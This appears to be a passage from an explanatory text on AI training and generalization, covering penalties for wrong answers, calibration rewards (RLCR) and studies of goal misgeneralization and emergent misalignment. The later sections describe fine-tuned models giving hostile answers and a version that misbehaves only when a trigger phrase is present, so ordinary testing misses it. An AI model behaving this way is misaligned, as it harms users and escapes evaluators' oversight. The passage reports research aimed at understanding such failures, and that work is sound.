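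The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 25 right, and another answers 50 and gets 22 right. The first has higher accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses 3 points, it scores −200 and the second scores −62. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report a similar real case in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On a test of obscure facts, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. They also had four frontier models answer each of 4,326 questions twice and abstain if the two answers were inconsistent. This reduced errors in every model but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

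Better scoring removes a reason to guess, but a model can follow the rule only if it can estimate its own chance of being right. On unfamiliar questions, that estimate depends on inductive bias as much as the answer does.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train this estimate directly. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 along with its answer. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

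$$c - (q-c)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where the reward is $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Some other penalties would not have this effect. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

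Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They tested it on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, measured within groups of answers that have similar confidence.

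| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other tasks, accuracy | Other tasks, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RL for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RL for correct answers alone worsened calibration on the other tasks, while RLCR roughly halved the original error there. Some of the benefit of RLCR evidently carried over to tasks outside its training prompts. But the remaining error was seven times as large as on HotpotQA, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. The pretraining corpus probably contained similar questions, so these results do not show what would happen on inputs outside the corpus's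 support.

Later results are mixed. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter model with a similar reward. In the longest run, stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The paper cautions that these runs had little tuning. Fine-tuning the same model on examples of suitable confidence worked much better, with a calibration error of 0.03 on familiar questions.

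*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses the related problem of stated confidence often clustering on a few values even after RL. Adding a fine-tuning stage before RLCR improved calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks. With RLCR alone, a small Gemma model had an average calibration error of 19% on three familiar benchmarks and 28% on three unfamiliar ones. But its error on one familiar benchmark was 30%, higher than on two of the unfamiliar ones, so unfamiliarity is not the only source of poor calibration.

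### Training for good conduct

Developers also train models to behave well, for instance by refusing to help with crimes. Developers can evaluate a model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations, so the training objective again does not determine how the model behaves in other situations.

In an early demonstration, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and co-authors trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end. Levels with the coin elsewhere were outside the support of the training distribution, so reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward on every training level. Moving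 the coin in a small percentage of training levels made the failure much rarer. The researchers created the ambiguity deliberately and used small networks without pretraining, so the experiment does not indicate how often such failures occur in practice.

In 2025, Betley and co-authors reported a more surprising case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were clearly harmful or hostile to humans, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the share was about 6%.

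In the control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the apparent intent behind it also mattered.

The fine-tuning loss contains no term for questions about ruling the world, so it would be equally low if the model had kept its old answers to them. A small linear model shows why training might change them anyway. Suppose the output is $w_1 + w_2$ on coding requests and $w_1$ on everything else, and both weights start at zero. Training the output on coding requests towards −1 changes both weights equally, and each ends at −½. The output on everything else therefore also falls to −½, although all the training examples were coding requests. The solution that changes only the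 output on coding requests, $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = -1$, fits the training data equally well but has a larger sum of squared weights.

Later experiments support this kind of explanation. Turner, Soligo and co-authors fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and found that they could confine the change in behaviour to medicine by penalising differences in other answers. Without the penalty, the models' behaviour changed more generally, which achieved a low loss with smaller changes to the weights than the narrow change required. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with disreputable characters in the pretraining text. Strengthening this pattern increased the harmful answers, and weakening it reduced them. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the original behaviour.

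These results concern answers that the fine-tuning data left open. The questions were not outside the support of pretraining, since the web contains plenty of talk about ruling the world. Most of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers also remained acceptable, but ordinary testing can miss the harmful ones. Betley and co-authors trained another version to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. That version gave harmful answers to the unrelated questions about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was absent.
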